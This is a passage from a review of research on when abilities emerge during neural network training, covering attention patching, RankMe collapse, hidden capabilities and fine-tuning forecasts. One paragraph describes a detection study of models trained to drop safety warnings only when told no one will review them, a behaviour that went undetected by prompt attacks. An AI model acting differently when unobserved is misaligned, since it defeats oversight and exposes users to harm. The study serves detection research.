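3. For every input, run a chosen reference checkpoint too, and use its attention patterns in place of the new model's own. The reference stays fixed, and the new model learns everything else.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns taken from the reference model after its plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally helped more than patterns from earlier ones, and most of the improvement came during the reference model's plateau. So the reference model's attention was becoming much more useful for learning facts while its loss hardly moved.

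Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, because they made learning slower than an untrained model's patterns did. Untrained attention is spread almost evenly, so names receive some of it. By step 500, the reference model's attention had concentrated on the words that show which attribute comes next, because those words are enough to predict the general distribution of answers. Names received less attention than before training. A model that has to keep using these patterns gets little information from the name and sends few corrections back to it. In ordinary training, attention moves back to names during the plateau.

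The name-gathering part formed much sooner, within a few hundred steps. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it helps the model predict which template comes next, presumably because each person had a different selection of 20 templates. It was therefore useful long before the model could recall any facts, so its appearance is a poor warning of recall, like that of the previous-token heads in Howe's second artificial language.

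The patching experiment used only one seed, although the learning curves from five seeds varied little. The researchers replaced the patterns in every layer at once, so the result does not show which heads mattered. Their evidence that names are key is a rise in attention to names during the plateau, which they describe as purely correlational. A late reference checkpoint has also already learned the facts, so its attention could in principle reveal some of the answers. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the patterns improved mostly before the reference model had learned the facts.

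The plateau also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention patterns and carries information forward in a running summary. Connecting an error to the right part of the input may therefore be a general problem, and attention may be how transformers solve it.

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) offers a partial parallel in GPT-2 Small, which had already trained on natural text. The paper followed the model's circuits for new facts during further training. Heads that help to extract the answer grew from almost zero as a share of the circuit's parts, while the share of heads concerned with the relation (such as "studied at") fell. Both shares then levelled off. This order resembles the shift from attribute words to names, but it does not show how far either change preceded correct recall.

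### Blocking a structure and supplying one

Part of the ability never developed in BERT when the penalty blocked the structure, which is evidence that the structure is necessary for that part. The attention-patching experiment shows that supplying the attention patterns was enough to remove the plateau, but not that a model must have them to learn the task. Zucchet and colleagues think a network can still learn it without the circuit, but only slowly.

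The attention patterns are also not enough for recall, because the patched model still had to learn the facts. In another experiment, they trained a finished model on new people. Its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps because much of what it had stored about them was overwritten, even though its attention patterns hardly changed and still picked out the right parts of the text.

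Patching is also the cleaner intervention because it leaves the initial weights and the task unchanged, whereas the penalty on BERT added a second objective that conflicted with prediction. Like the clamping of induction subcircuits, patching supplies one part and lets the rest learn, but it takes that part from a trained model. Researchers therefore don't need to know what a perfect version of the part would look like, and could try the method on abilities whose circuits nobody has worked out. They would still need a finished training run to take the part from, so patching can explain a plateau but cannot predict when the plateau in a first run will end.

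Researchers can make these measurements during training, whereas restricted loss for modular addition requires a finished run. They can compute the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) at each checkpoint using parsed sentences, and the attention that names receive using text with the names marked. But they still have to decide in advance that syntax or names are worth tracking.

### Waiting for enough data

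The plateau might lengthen with the number of people for reasons that have little to do with circuits. A model cannot tell that a university belongs to one particular person until it has seen that person more than once, which takes longer when there are more people. Zucchet and colleagues consider this explanation, and the near-proportional growth of the plateau supports it. However, a model with patched-in attention patterns began to learn facts without seeing any extra biographies, so learning the facts did not itself require the long plateau. Without patching, a model apparently needs so many examples because it has to learn the attention patterns.

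Their experiments with the training data support the same conclusion. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, and final knowledge improved when the model trained on a small group first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached 95% accuracy. Training on 83,000 people alone would have covered only 63% of the full set, so the schedule's success did not come simply from training on fewer people. The attention patterns that a model learns on a few people seem to work for the rest.

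In an ordinary run, training steps and the amount of data seen increase together, so it is hard to tell which one a structure depends on. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two for syntactic attention. They trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and examined each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. UAS was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes. The models' errors also changed abruptly, so syntactic attention did not clearly appear at smaller dataset sizes than the change in behaviour.

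They also analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find one informative token among several uninformative ones. The best solution depends on α = *N*/*D*, where *N* is the number of training sequences and *D* is the number of dimensions in each token's representation. As α passes certain critical values, the best solution abruptly changes to one in which heads align with different hidden features, starting with the strongest. Below those values, more training on the same data would not make the heads specialise, because the specialised solution does not yet fit best. The calculation relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for this kind of problem, although simulations agree with it.

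With weak regularisation and little data, the simplified layer can also reach a state where its heads differ only because each has fitted different chance patterns in the training data, and none has found a real feature. An early warning based on head specialisation could therefore go off in a model that has learned nothing useful. UAS is less prone to this error because it compares attention with a correct parse, but researchers can make that comparison only when they already know what the heads should find.

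## Collapse and recovery of representations before hard tasks are learned

Researchers can score attention to names or grammatical partners only because they know what a solution should attend to. When they don't know how a network performs a task, they need a measure that assumes less. One candidate is the number of directions that the network's activations use, although it gave mixed results in grokking. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) tracked this number across eight tasks and reports that it changed before models learned each hard task, at every model size. The order is real, but most of it is explained by how early the change happens.

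### Counting directions with RankMe

Billa's main measure is RankMe. To compute it, a researcher runs a set of examples through the network and puts the activations from one layer into a table, with one row per example. The table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

*p*ᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

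With four equal singular values, each share is 0.25, the entropy of the shares is ln 4, and RankMe is 4. If the values are 17, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and RankMe is 1.8.

Roy and Vetterli introduced the formula in 2007 as the "effective rank". *RankMe* (2022) gave it its current name and, unlike Billa, used it to judge how useful a network's representations will be on new datasets, without labels. The formula converts the same kind of entropy that Truong and colleagues tracked during grokking into a number of directions. Some researchers use shares of variance, which are proportional to the squared singular values, instead of shares of the singular values themselves. In the second example that gives 1.07 instead of 1.8, so RankMe values from different studies are not always comparable.

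### Collapse, recovery, then accuracy

Billa trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each was trained on eight tasks at once, using freshly generated examples at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 combinations of task, level and model size. A task counted as learned once at least 50% of answers were completely correct for three checkpoints in a row. The only two combinations not learned were two-digit multiplication in the smallest model and in the largest, whose training stopped at step 18,000.

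These are the steps at which the smallest and largest models learned the middle level of each task:

| Task | 405,000 weights | 151 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 400 |
| Reverse five digits | 700 | 400 |
| Compare two-digit numbers | 400 | 100 |
| Parity of six bits | 900 | 900 |
| Sort five digits | 1,100 | 500 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Remainder after division | 6,500 | 3,500 |
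| Multiply one digit by two | 6,900 | 3,400 |

Billa calls the last three tasks hard and the others easy. For every task, RankMe in the final layer fell sharply at the start of training, reached a floor and then partly recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks rose only later. The deepest layers collapsed most in all 32 combinations of task and model size that Billa checked. When the 7.4-million-weight model was at its low point on remainders, for example, RankMe was 10.4 in the first layer and 2.2 in the last. According to Billa, this is because the layers nearest the output receive the strongest gradient and so adapt first.

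The floor for remainders was about 2 at every model size. Billa connects this with the circle on which networks place numbers in modular arithmetic, since a circle needs two dimensions. But the floor is probably weak evidence about the eventual solution, because the network cannot yet compute remainders at that point, and the finished network that Nanda and colleagues studied used ten directions.

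### The precursor rates

Billa compared five measures on the smallest model, using the eight combinations of hard task and level that it learned. The precursor rate is the share of these in which the measure's turning point came before the task was learned:

| Measure | What it describes | Precursor rate |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by the activations | 8 of 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but noisy |
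| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8, but noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 |
| Local learning coefficient | Degeneracy of the loss landscape | No distinct event |

Billa prefers RankMe because its curve is clean and it takes about a second to compute. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned each of the three hard tasks, at all six model sizes and with three random seeds (54 of 54 cases). When Billa counted all three levels, one case in nine did not follow this order in the models with 25 and 85 million weights. The exception was presumably one-digit multiplication, the hard task those models learned soonest.

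Larger models showed no such lead on easy tasks because they learned those tasks during the collapse. Billa concludes that a precursor is detectable only when a task is hard relative to the model's capacity.

### An early event comes before everything learned later

That conclusion is nearly true by definition. Billa treats roughly the first 1,000 steps as the period of collapse, and a February 2026 version of the paper defined hard tasks as those that take more than 1,000 steps to learn. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps of every run will therefore come before those tasks are learned. For instance, the learning rate finished its scheduled rise at step 1,000, and no model in the main runs learned the middle level of a hard task before step 2,600, so the end of that rise would also have a precursor rate of 100%. The peak in the local learning coefficient, at around step 400, would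 have the same rate if it counted as an event.

The length of the lead therefore depends almost entirely on the task. The 7.4-million-weight model learned one-digit multiplication at step 1,100 and two-digit multiplication at step 56,000. If a collapse ended at step 1,000, its lead would be 9% of the emergence time for one-digit multiplication and 98% for two-digit multiplication.

The same problem arises outside machine learning. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs of an abrupt transition but never have one. Ruling this out here would require the false-alarm rate on tasks that a network fails to learn, but Billa's precursor rates exclude those tasks. The smallest model never learned two-digit multiplication, so it contributes eight cases instead of nine, even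 though the collapse is supposed to happen for every task.

The depth of the collapse might still help predict the order in which tasks are learned when its timing does not. Early RankMe values put a hard and an easy task in the right order 93% of the time, but they did no better than chance within either group, because tasks and models with similar values can learn at very different speeds. On remainders, for example, the minimum was about 2 in every model, but the smallest model took 16,000 steps to learn the hardest level and the largest took 5,800. In the February version, Billa also tested pairs of tasks whose order reversed between model sizes, and RankMe was right only 26% of the time. Billa acknowledged the limitation in that version, describing the contribution as an anatomy of emergence, "not a prediction tool".

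Some of the easy tasks may not have been learned when Billa says they were. The answer to a parity question is either "odd" or "even", so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, which is the threshold. Always answering "less" would score almost as well on comparisons of random two-digit numbers. On one-digit numbers, that answer scores about 45% because ties are more common. This may be why the smallest model took 1,100 steps to reach the threshold on one-digit comparisons but only 400 on two-digit ones.

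### Outputs that were already improving

Accuracy on complete answers can hide gradual progress, so Billa also used the log-probability of the correct answer to date when a model learned a task. When the threshold for learning was halfway between the initial and final values, RankMe's precursor rate on hard tasks was 100% in the smallest model, 33% in the two middle-sized ones and 22% in the model with 85 million weights. When the threshold was only a quarter of the way from the initial value to the final one, the rate was zero at every size tested.

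Billa replies that accuracy at the halfway point was at most 15%, so the models could not yet do the tasks. At 90% of the way up, where accuracy was 50% to 90%, the precursor rate was 100% again. This is a fair answer if the question is when an ability becomes usable. The early gains may also come from learning what an answer looks like, as with the Brier scores that Du and colleagues measured. Even so, the outputs of the larger models had usually begun to change before RankMe reached its low point.

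Billa then used linear probes to test whether the activations contained the answers before the models could give them. At the last checkpoint before each task was learned, the probe predicted individual answer tokens much more accurately than the model produced complete answers:

| Task, smallest model | Complete answers right | Probe, tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0% | 81% |
| Compare | 49% | 94% |
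| Sort | 34% | 98% |
| Add | 43% | 75% |
| Multiply | 44% | 76% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, which could account for the whole gap on some tasks. Most products of a one-digit and a two-digit number have three digits. A model that got each digit right 76% of the time, with independent errors, would get 44% of three-digit answers completely right, which matches the model's score. The probe should be compared with the model's accuracy on single tokens. Copying and sorting are better evidence, because their gaps are too large for this explanation.

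Probes also scored well on some tasks, such as comparison, before any training. Billa attributes this to the probe's own ability to map structured inputs to a few possible answers. Such baseline scores can be high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which a linear readout still explained about 38% of the variation in places' locations after every transformer block was randomised. But Billa also reports that, for addition, multiplication and sorting, probe accuracy in the smallest model improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one, which a high baseline in an untrained network cannot explain.

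In the study's only intervention, Billa froze one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, the model learned the hardest addition problems 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning addition. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

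### The 49,000-step lead in Pythia

Billa repeated the measurements on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. On seven sets of prompts, including grammar, facts and arithmetic, RankMe fell by 50% to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered. None of the seven showed a precursor. In the February version, Billa took this to mean that ordinary pretraining lacks the clear task boundaries that a precursor needs. In the later version, Billa says that these abilities are easy for models with at least 410 million weights.

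The second explanation does not fit well with the data given for the first. The February version reported a sharp change in the largest model's arithmetic at around step 65,000, which is late for an easy task. The grammar prompts test subject-verb agreement, which the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested had not learned by step 512. Under the rule Billa applied to the small models, a low point by step 256 would count as a precursor of agreement too.

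To find a harder test, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which a model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. The largest model scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on these prompts reached its floor at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa gives the lead as roughly 49,000 steps, but other pairs of points are just as defensible:

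| Point on the RankMe curve | Point on the accuracy curve | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, step 1,000 | Still 0%, step 10,000 | More than 9,000 |
| Recovered, step 1,000 | 24%, step 50,000 | 49,000 |
| Lowest, step 32 | 50%, step 143,000 | Almost 143,000 |

The 410-million-weight model's RankMe also reached its minimum at step 32, at 6.8 compared with 7.8 for the larger model, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Anyone who took the collapse and recovery as a sign that the ability was coming would have expected it in both models. Billa describes the smaller model as right at the limit of its capacity, and acknowledges that one task is not enough to confirm the pattern.

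Billa also suggests that small models could help predict what happens in large ones, because ranking the seven prompt sets by RankMe gave almost the same order at all three model sizes. Some of that agreement probably comes from the prompt sets themselves, because RankMe cannot exceed the number of examples in a set, and the in-context learning set had only 16.

### Phases in larger language models

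Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, had already found an early collapse in Pythia and OLMo-2 models. They computed RankMe from shares of variance, using the final layer's activations at the last token of ordinary web texts. Pretraining went through three phases:

1. **Warmup.** RankMe collapsed while the learning rate was rising, and the models produced repetitive text.
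2. **Expansion.** RankMe grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data, and this match peaked late in the phase.
3. **Compression.** RankMe fell again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

The change from expansion to compression is a more interesting candidate for a warning sign than the initial collapse, because it comes later and occurs alongside a particular improvement. But Li and colleagues report that the change and the improvement coincide, not that one comes before the other. The 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model also seems to expand and compress again late in training, so an observer could not be sure that a given peak in expansion was the last.

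RankMe also has no consistent relationship with ability. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, between −0.62 and −0.89 depending on the model, but two quantities that both drift during training will often correlate. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia 1B, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about chance. When they removed only those ten, it was 85%. The directions that contribute most to RankMe were therefore not the ones the model needed for these questions.

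A simplified model suggests that the phases come from general features of training rather than from learning a particular ability. In this model, a linear network learning to classify inputs goes through all three phases if some classes are much more common than others and its representations have fewer dimensions than there are classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation vectors have dimensions. The network first separates the common classes, then its representations expand, and finally it fits the rare classes by reusing its dominant directions. If either condition is missing, the compression phase disappears. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also found expansion followed by compression in models trained on formal derivations before any ordinary text, though the timing differed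 between layers.

After pretraining, RankMe can rise or fall while a model improves. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-weight model through three further stages of training. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

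### What ends the collapse

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) provides better causal evidence, using small transformers that learn one task at a time. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Within about 50 steps, its activations at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point the same way. The network also began repeating the same token. Both effects faded between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling and attention was moving towards the right inputs.

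When the researchers multiplied attention to the correct inputs by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the network learned sooner. When they weakened that attention, the collapse and the plateau both lasted longer. Supplying the fully trained network's attention removed the plateau, but supplying its other components did not. So in these networks, the end of the collapse is connected to learning the task, which makes recovery a better candidate for a precursor than the collapse.

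Even so, an observer might not need to look inside the network, because the repetition is visible in its outputs. Recovery can also happen without new ability. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, multiplied the learning rate of eight healthy language models by 16 for 200 steps. A related count of directions collapsed within ten steps and later recovered in all eight. But the models finished with a loss 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than that of copies trained without the disturbance, so they typically gave the correct token only 35% to 42% as much probability as the copies did.

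## Capabilities a model holds before ordinary prompts bring them out

When a capability appears to emerge depends on the test used. If a model can already do a task but the standard prompt doesn't elicit the capability, the measured emergence time will be too late. An internal change that seems to precede the capability by thousands of training steps may then have happened at the same time.

Linguists and philosophers distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, its display in behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, argues that we may still credit a model with an ability after it fails if we have a plausible explanation for the failure that is better than the ability being absent. Researchers can look for such an explanation by keeping a checkpoint's weights fixed and changing how they prompt it.

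### Asking for a small blue circle

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each picture was 32 pixels square and showed one object, and the prompt was a list of numbers giving the object's colour and size. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. To draw a small blue circle on request, a model had to vary colour and size independently.

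A separate classifier judged whether each picture was red or blue and large or small. The researchers asked for small blue circles throughout training and plotted colour accuracy against size accuracy, which gives a path through what they call concept space. The models first got right whichever property differed more prominently in the training pictures, drawing small red circles when it was size and large blue ones when it was colour. Then the path turned sharply towards small blue circles.

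The researchers reproduced these paths with a simple model in which the point that training is heading for moves along an S-shaped curve:

target(*t*) = start + (end − start) / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *t*₀))).

Since they wrote the moving target into the equation, it describes the turn but does not explain it. Their more interesting evidence comes from asking for the same picture in other ways. One was to exaggerate the colour. If ordinary blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). Another was to change the activations *h* that the model computes from the prompt:

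*h*′ = *h* + α*h*_blue − β*h*_large,

where *h*_blue and *h*_large are the parts of *h* that lie along the directions for "blue" and "large". They also tried replacing the component that processes the prompt with the version from the end of training.

| Method | When five runs began to draw small blue circles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | About step 8,000 in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated colour | About step 6,000 in every run |
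| Changed activations | About step 6,000 in every run |
| Prompt component from the end of training | About step 6,000 in some runs only |

In the runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the gap is about 2,000 steps, or a quarter of the emergence time. Step 6,000 is also where the path turned. The researchers tried several strengths of each intervention and kept the best result, which makes the interventions look more effective. But the same attempts failed before the turn, so the interventions do not seem to create the ability by themselves.

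Park and colleagues conclude that the models acquired the ability suddenly at the turn and learned to connect it to ordinary prompts later. If that is right, the early sign could be seen without access to the model's internals, because exaggerating the colour changes only the prompt and the turn is visible in the pictures. Part of the gap could be a threshold effect, since the classifier checks whether a circle is blue, not whether it has the requested shade. If an ordinary prompt produced a purplish circle at step 6,000, a stronger one might have made the circle blue enough for the classifier to count it.

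The gap was much longer on photographs of celebrities. The model was trained on men with and without hats and on women without hats. Changing its activations began to produce women in hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts for them still failed after 2 million steps, about 1.5 million steps later. The earlier success therefore did not mean that ordinary prompts would soon work.

### Easier tests and late readouts

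Changing the test can sometimes reveal an ability earlier in a language model's training. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared tests of the same ability that made different extra demands. For example, they measured the probability that a model gave to the last word of a passage, with and without a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. With the prompt, the model must also understand the question. Across ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, the test without the prompt gave better results earlier in training. The model also did better on number puzzles earlier in training when it chose the answer from a list than when it wrote the answer out, though choosing from a list also makes it easier to guess correctly.

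Even a direct measurement of probabilities passes through a part of the model that is still learning. A language model scores each possible next token *v* by multiplying its final activations *h* by a list of weights for that token, *w*_v. These lists together form the readout. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "are" to "is" if

*h* · (*w*_are − *w*_is) > 0.

The activations may separate singular from plural subjects along some other direction, in which case a linear probe can find the difference but the model's answer does not reflect it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found this early in the training of Pythia models. Chance is 50% in each column:

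| Model and task | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Model's answers, step 512 | Model's answers, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet are" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet are" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators likes" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 79% |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 99% |

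On the simple sentences, the models' answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the lead is too short to measure. The model still got a fifth of the sentences about the author wrong at the end of training, so a perfect probe score can be a poor guide to when the answers will improve. With "himself" and "herself", the probe and the answers improved together.

The evidence does not show that the models could already do agreement at step 512. He and colleagues combined the step-512 activations with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best combination did no better than chance, so a slow readout cannot be the whole explanation. The result has the same limit as Billa's probes on algorithmic tasks, which detected answers that the models may have had no way to use.

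A training experiment gives better evidence that the readout matters. The researchers trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. They measured how much a probe could tell about how common the next token was, and compared this with what the model's own predictions showed. The slower the readout learned, the larger the gap between the two early in training. The gap had closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow one. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A setting that hardly affects the finished model can therefore change when a capability appears in behaviour. However, there was only one run per setting, and changing the readout's learning rate also changed the activations the readout had to read.

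### An internal reading while accuracy was at chance

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, studied a transformer with 30 million weights that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before answering. The model learned an invented world of entities and relations. A two-hop question names an entity and two relations to follow in turn, such as "Who is the teacher of Ann's mother?" With 40 possible answers, a random guess is right 2.5% of the time.

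At one point in training, the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions was 0.025. An internal measure meant to respond to a question's content was 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control based on how the question was parsed. Lam-Muir had decided in advance that anything up to 89.5 could be due to confounding, and the measure was 3.75 above that limit.

Lam-Muir calls the result only a "local descriptive" ordering, meaning that at this point in training the measure was above its boundary while accuracy was near the floor. The result does not show when any mechanism formed, and Lam-Muir does not claim that the model had worked out the answers or used the content the measure detected. This caution seems right given the modest margin.

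Linear probes in the same study also detected weak traces of answers that the model did not yet give. For questions in English-like sentences, a probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a baseline based only on how common each answer was. For questions in abstract symbols, the figures were 10.2% and 4.6%.

Lam-Muir wanted to follow these traces through training, but the design made this impossible. The probe used only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly, so questions left the sample as the model learned them. A rising or falling curve could have come from changes in the model or in which questions remained. No fixed set of questions covered all 40 answers adequately across even two neighbouring checkpoints. Any study that looks for early signs only in examples the model still gets wrong risks the same problem.

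With the English-like questions, the model took 13,055 epochs to master three-hop questions, and during that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right. Once four-hop questions were added to training, it mastered them in eight epochs. Lam-Muir points out that this sequence alone does not show that the ability was nearly there all along.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

If a little extra training is enough to produce an ability, the model may have been close to it already. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecast. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, and four benchmarks: MMLU, school maths problems, everyday reasoning and judging whether sentences are acceptable English. They described each model by its pretraining loss *L* and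 fitted

performance = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Performance stays at *B* until the loss falls to *E*, and then rises. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of the task, moved *E* to a higher loss, so weaker models began to improve. More examples moved it further. The researchers fitted this shift as

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

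The researchers fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-weight model, whose checkpoints were all at or near chance when prompted. On all four benchmarks, it predicted the loss at which the models began to improve to within 0.1 nats. The predictions worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for the maths problems, but only about twice ahead for the other two benchmarks.

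These forecasts are about larger models and do not predict the step at which a particular run will gain an ability. The 3-billion-weight run never clearly gained the abilities that its checkpoints helped to predict. Because the formula uses pretraining loss, someone could try converting its prediction into a step of a longer run, but Snell and colleagues did not test that. The method requires many rounds of fine-tuning and someone who already knows which task to fine-tune on, but it requires no internal measurement.

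Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning works. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up an internal change that had not yet happened.

### A true precursor or a weak test?

In most of these cases, it is also uncertain whether the test was too weak or the early signal was a true precursor. A weak test would mean the model already had the whole ability and lacked only a connection to ordinary prompts or outputs, while a true precursor would mean only part of the mechanism had formed. The small blue circles fit the weak-test explanation better, because a stronger prompt was enough to bring out the ability. The agreement results look more like a precursor, because no readout tested could turn the early activations into correct answers.

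Fine-tuning cannot settle the matter simply by succeeding, because it can also teach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can start from the same score. They propose measuring how much a model learns during fine-tuning by adding up, over the training examples, how much worse it predicts each new example than the finished model predicts unseen ones:

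EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per example, and ends with a loss of zero. If its loss drops to zero after ten examples, the total loss over training is about 20 bits. If its loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 10,000 bits, which looks much more like training taught the model a new ability. A small total doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a few examples can sometimes teach a simple rule.

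Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show why the amount of fine-tuning needs to be controlled. They trained some models to behave badly only when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out safety warnings. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish these models from matched controls. Fine-tuning a random 5% of the trainable weights on examples of the bad behaviour did distinguish them, because models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. Fine-tuning all the weights largely removed this difference. Every model was capable of these behaviours, so the method may not carry over to abilities.

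An experiment to separate the two explanations could combine these ideas:

1. Before training, fix the standard test, some stronger prompts and a small dose of fine-tuning.
2. Apply them to copies of many checkpoints, including checkpoints from runs whose data makes the ability impossible to learn. If the dose works there too, it is teaching the ability.
3. Take the first checkpoint at which the stronger prompts or the dose work. In one copy, freeze everything except the parts that read the prompt and produce the output. In another, freeze only those parts. Then continue ordinary training on both.

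If the test was too weak, the copy that can change only its input and output parts should pass the standard test at about the same time as an unfrozen copy. If the mechanism was incomplete, that copy should stall, while the copy that can still change its middle layers might pass. Replacing the prompt component in the image models came close to this experiment, but the replacement came from the end of training and worked in only some runs.

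A hidden capability may also develop gradually. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The more games a model was pretrained on, the faster it improved on the puzzles, and the relationship was roughly linear. If readiness usually grows this steadily, measuring how much fine-tuning each checkpoint needs to show an ability would be more informative than identifying a single point in training when the ability appeared.

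## How much lead time the cases give

The leads in the previous sections range from zero to more than 90% of the emergence time. Some of this variation comes from real differences between abilities, but much of it comes from how researchers chose their thresholds, checkpoints and cases.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an internal change and an ability that appeared together. They examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten training runs for each size, and tested them on short prompts, such as a number sequence that starts to repeat and breaks off before the end. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the most likely. The token's probability stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the same interval,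 heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to attend to the previous token or to the token that the model had to copy.

The researchers then ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns from the later one, and this recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. So the rest of the network could use the right attention patterns before the network could produce them. Part of the mechanism formed ahead of the ability, which makes the result a weaker counterexample to early structure than it first appears. However, the researchers picked the 16 heads whose patterns helped most, and in a copying task, attention to the right token provides much of the answer.

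The table uses each study's own thresholds, although they are not equivalent.

| Internal signal | Behavioural event | Lead in steps | Share of emergence time | Signal fixed before the outcome? | Did an experiment test cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity: relevant weight doubles in the solvable network | Error falls below 49% | Depends on step size | 22% | Yes, from theory | Yes, nothing else changes |
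| Modular addition: excluded loss starts to rise | Loss on unseen sums starts to fall | 8,000 | 85% | No | Partly, by removing weight decay |
| Modular addition: effective dimension halves | Accuracy stays above 99.9% | 264,300 | 93% | No | Yes, with mixed results |
| Modular multiplication: class-distance ratio (ILDR) reaches 2.5 times its baseline | Accuracy passes 95% | 950 | 19% | Yes | Weakly |
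| Induction heads form | In-context learning improves | None measurable | About 0% | No | Yes |
| Previous-token head forms | Copying advantage reaches 2 nats | 975 | About 16% | Yes, with blind tests | Not in these runs |
| Syntactic attention forms in BERT | Grammar scores start to rise sharply | At most 10,000 | At most a third | No | Yes |
| Attention moves back to names | Model starts to recall facts | Part of the plateau | Not given | No | Yes |
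| RankMe collapses in small transformers | Accuracy on hard arithmetic reaches 50% | About 100 to 55,000 | 9% to 98% | No | Inconclusive |
| RankMe recovers in Pythia 2.8B | Accuracy on logical deduction reaches 24% | 49,000 | 98% | No | No |
| Changed activations produce small blue circles | Ordinary prompts produce them | 2,000 | 25% | No | No |
| Attention patterns for short prompts form in Pythia | Correct token becomes the most likely | Less than one checkpoint interval | Not measurable | No | Yes |

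The table leaves out the critical dimension because Chou and colleagues reported its fall before grokking as a share of its total fall, which cannot be converted into a number of steps.

### Long leads, short leads and simultaneous changes

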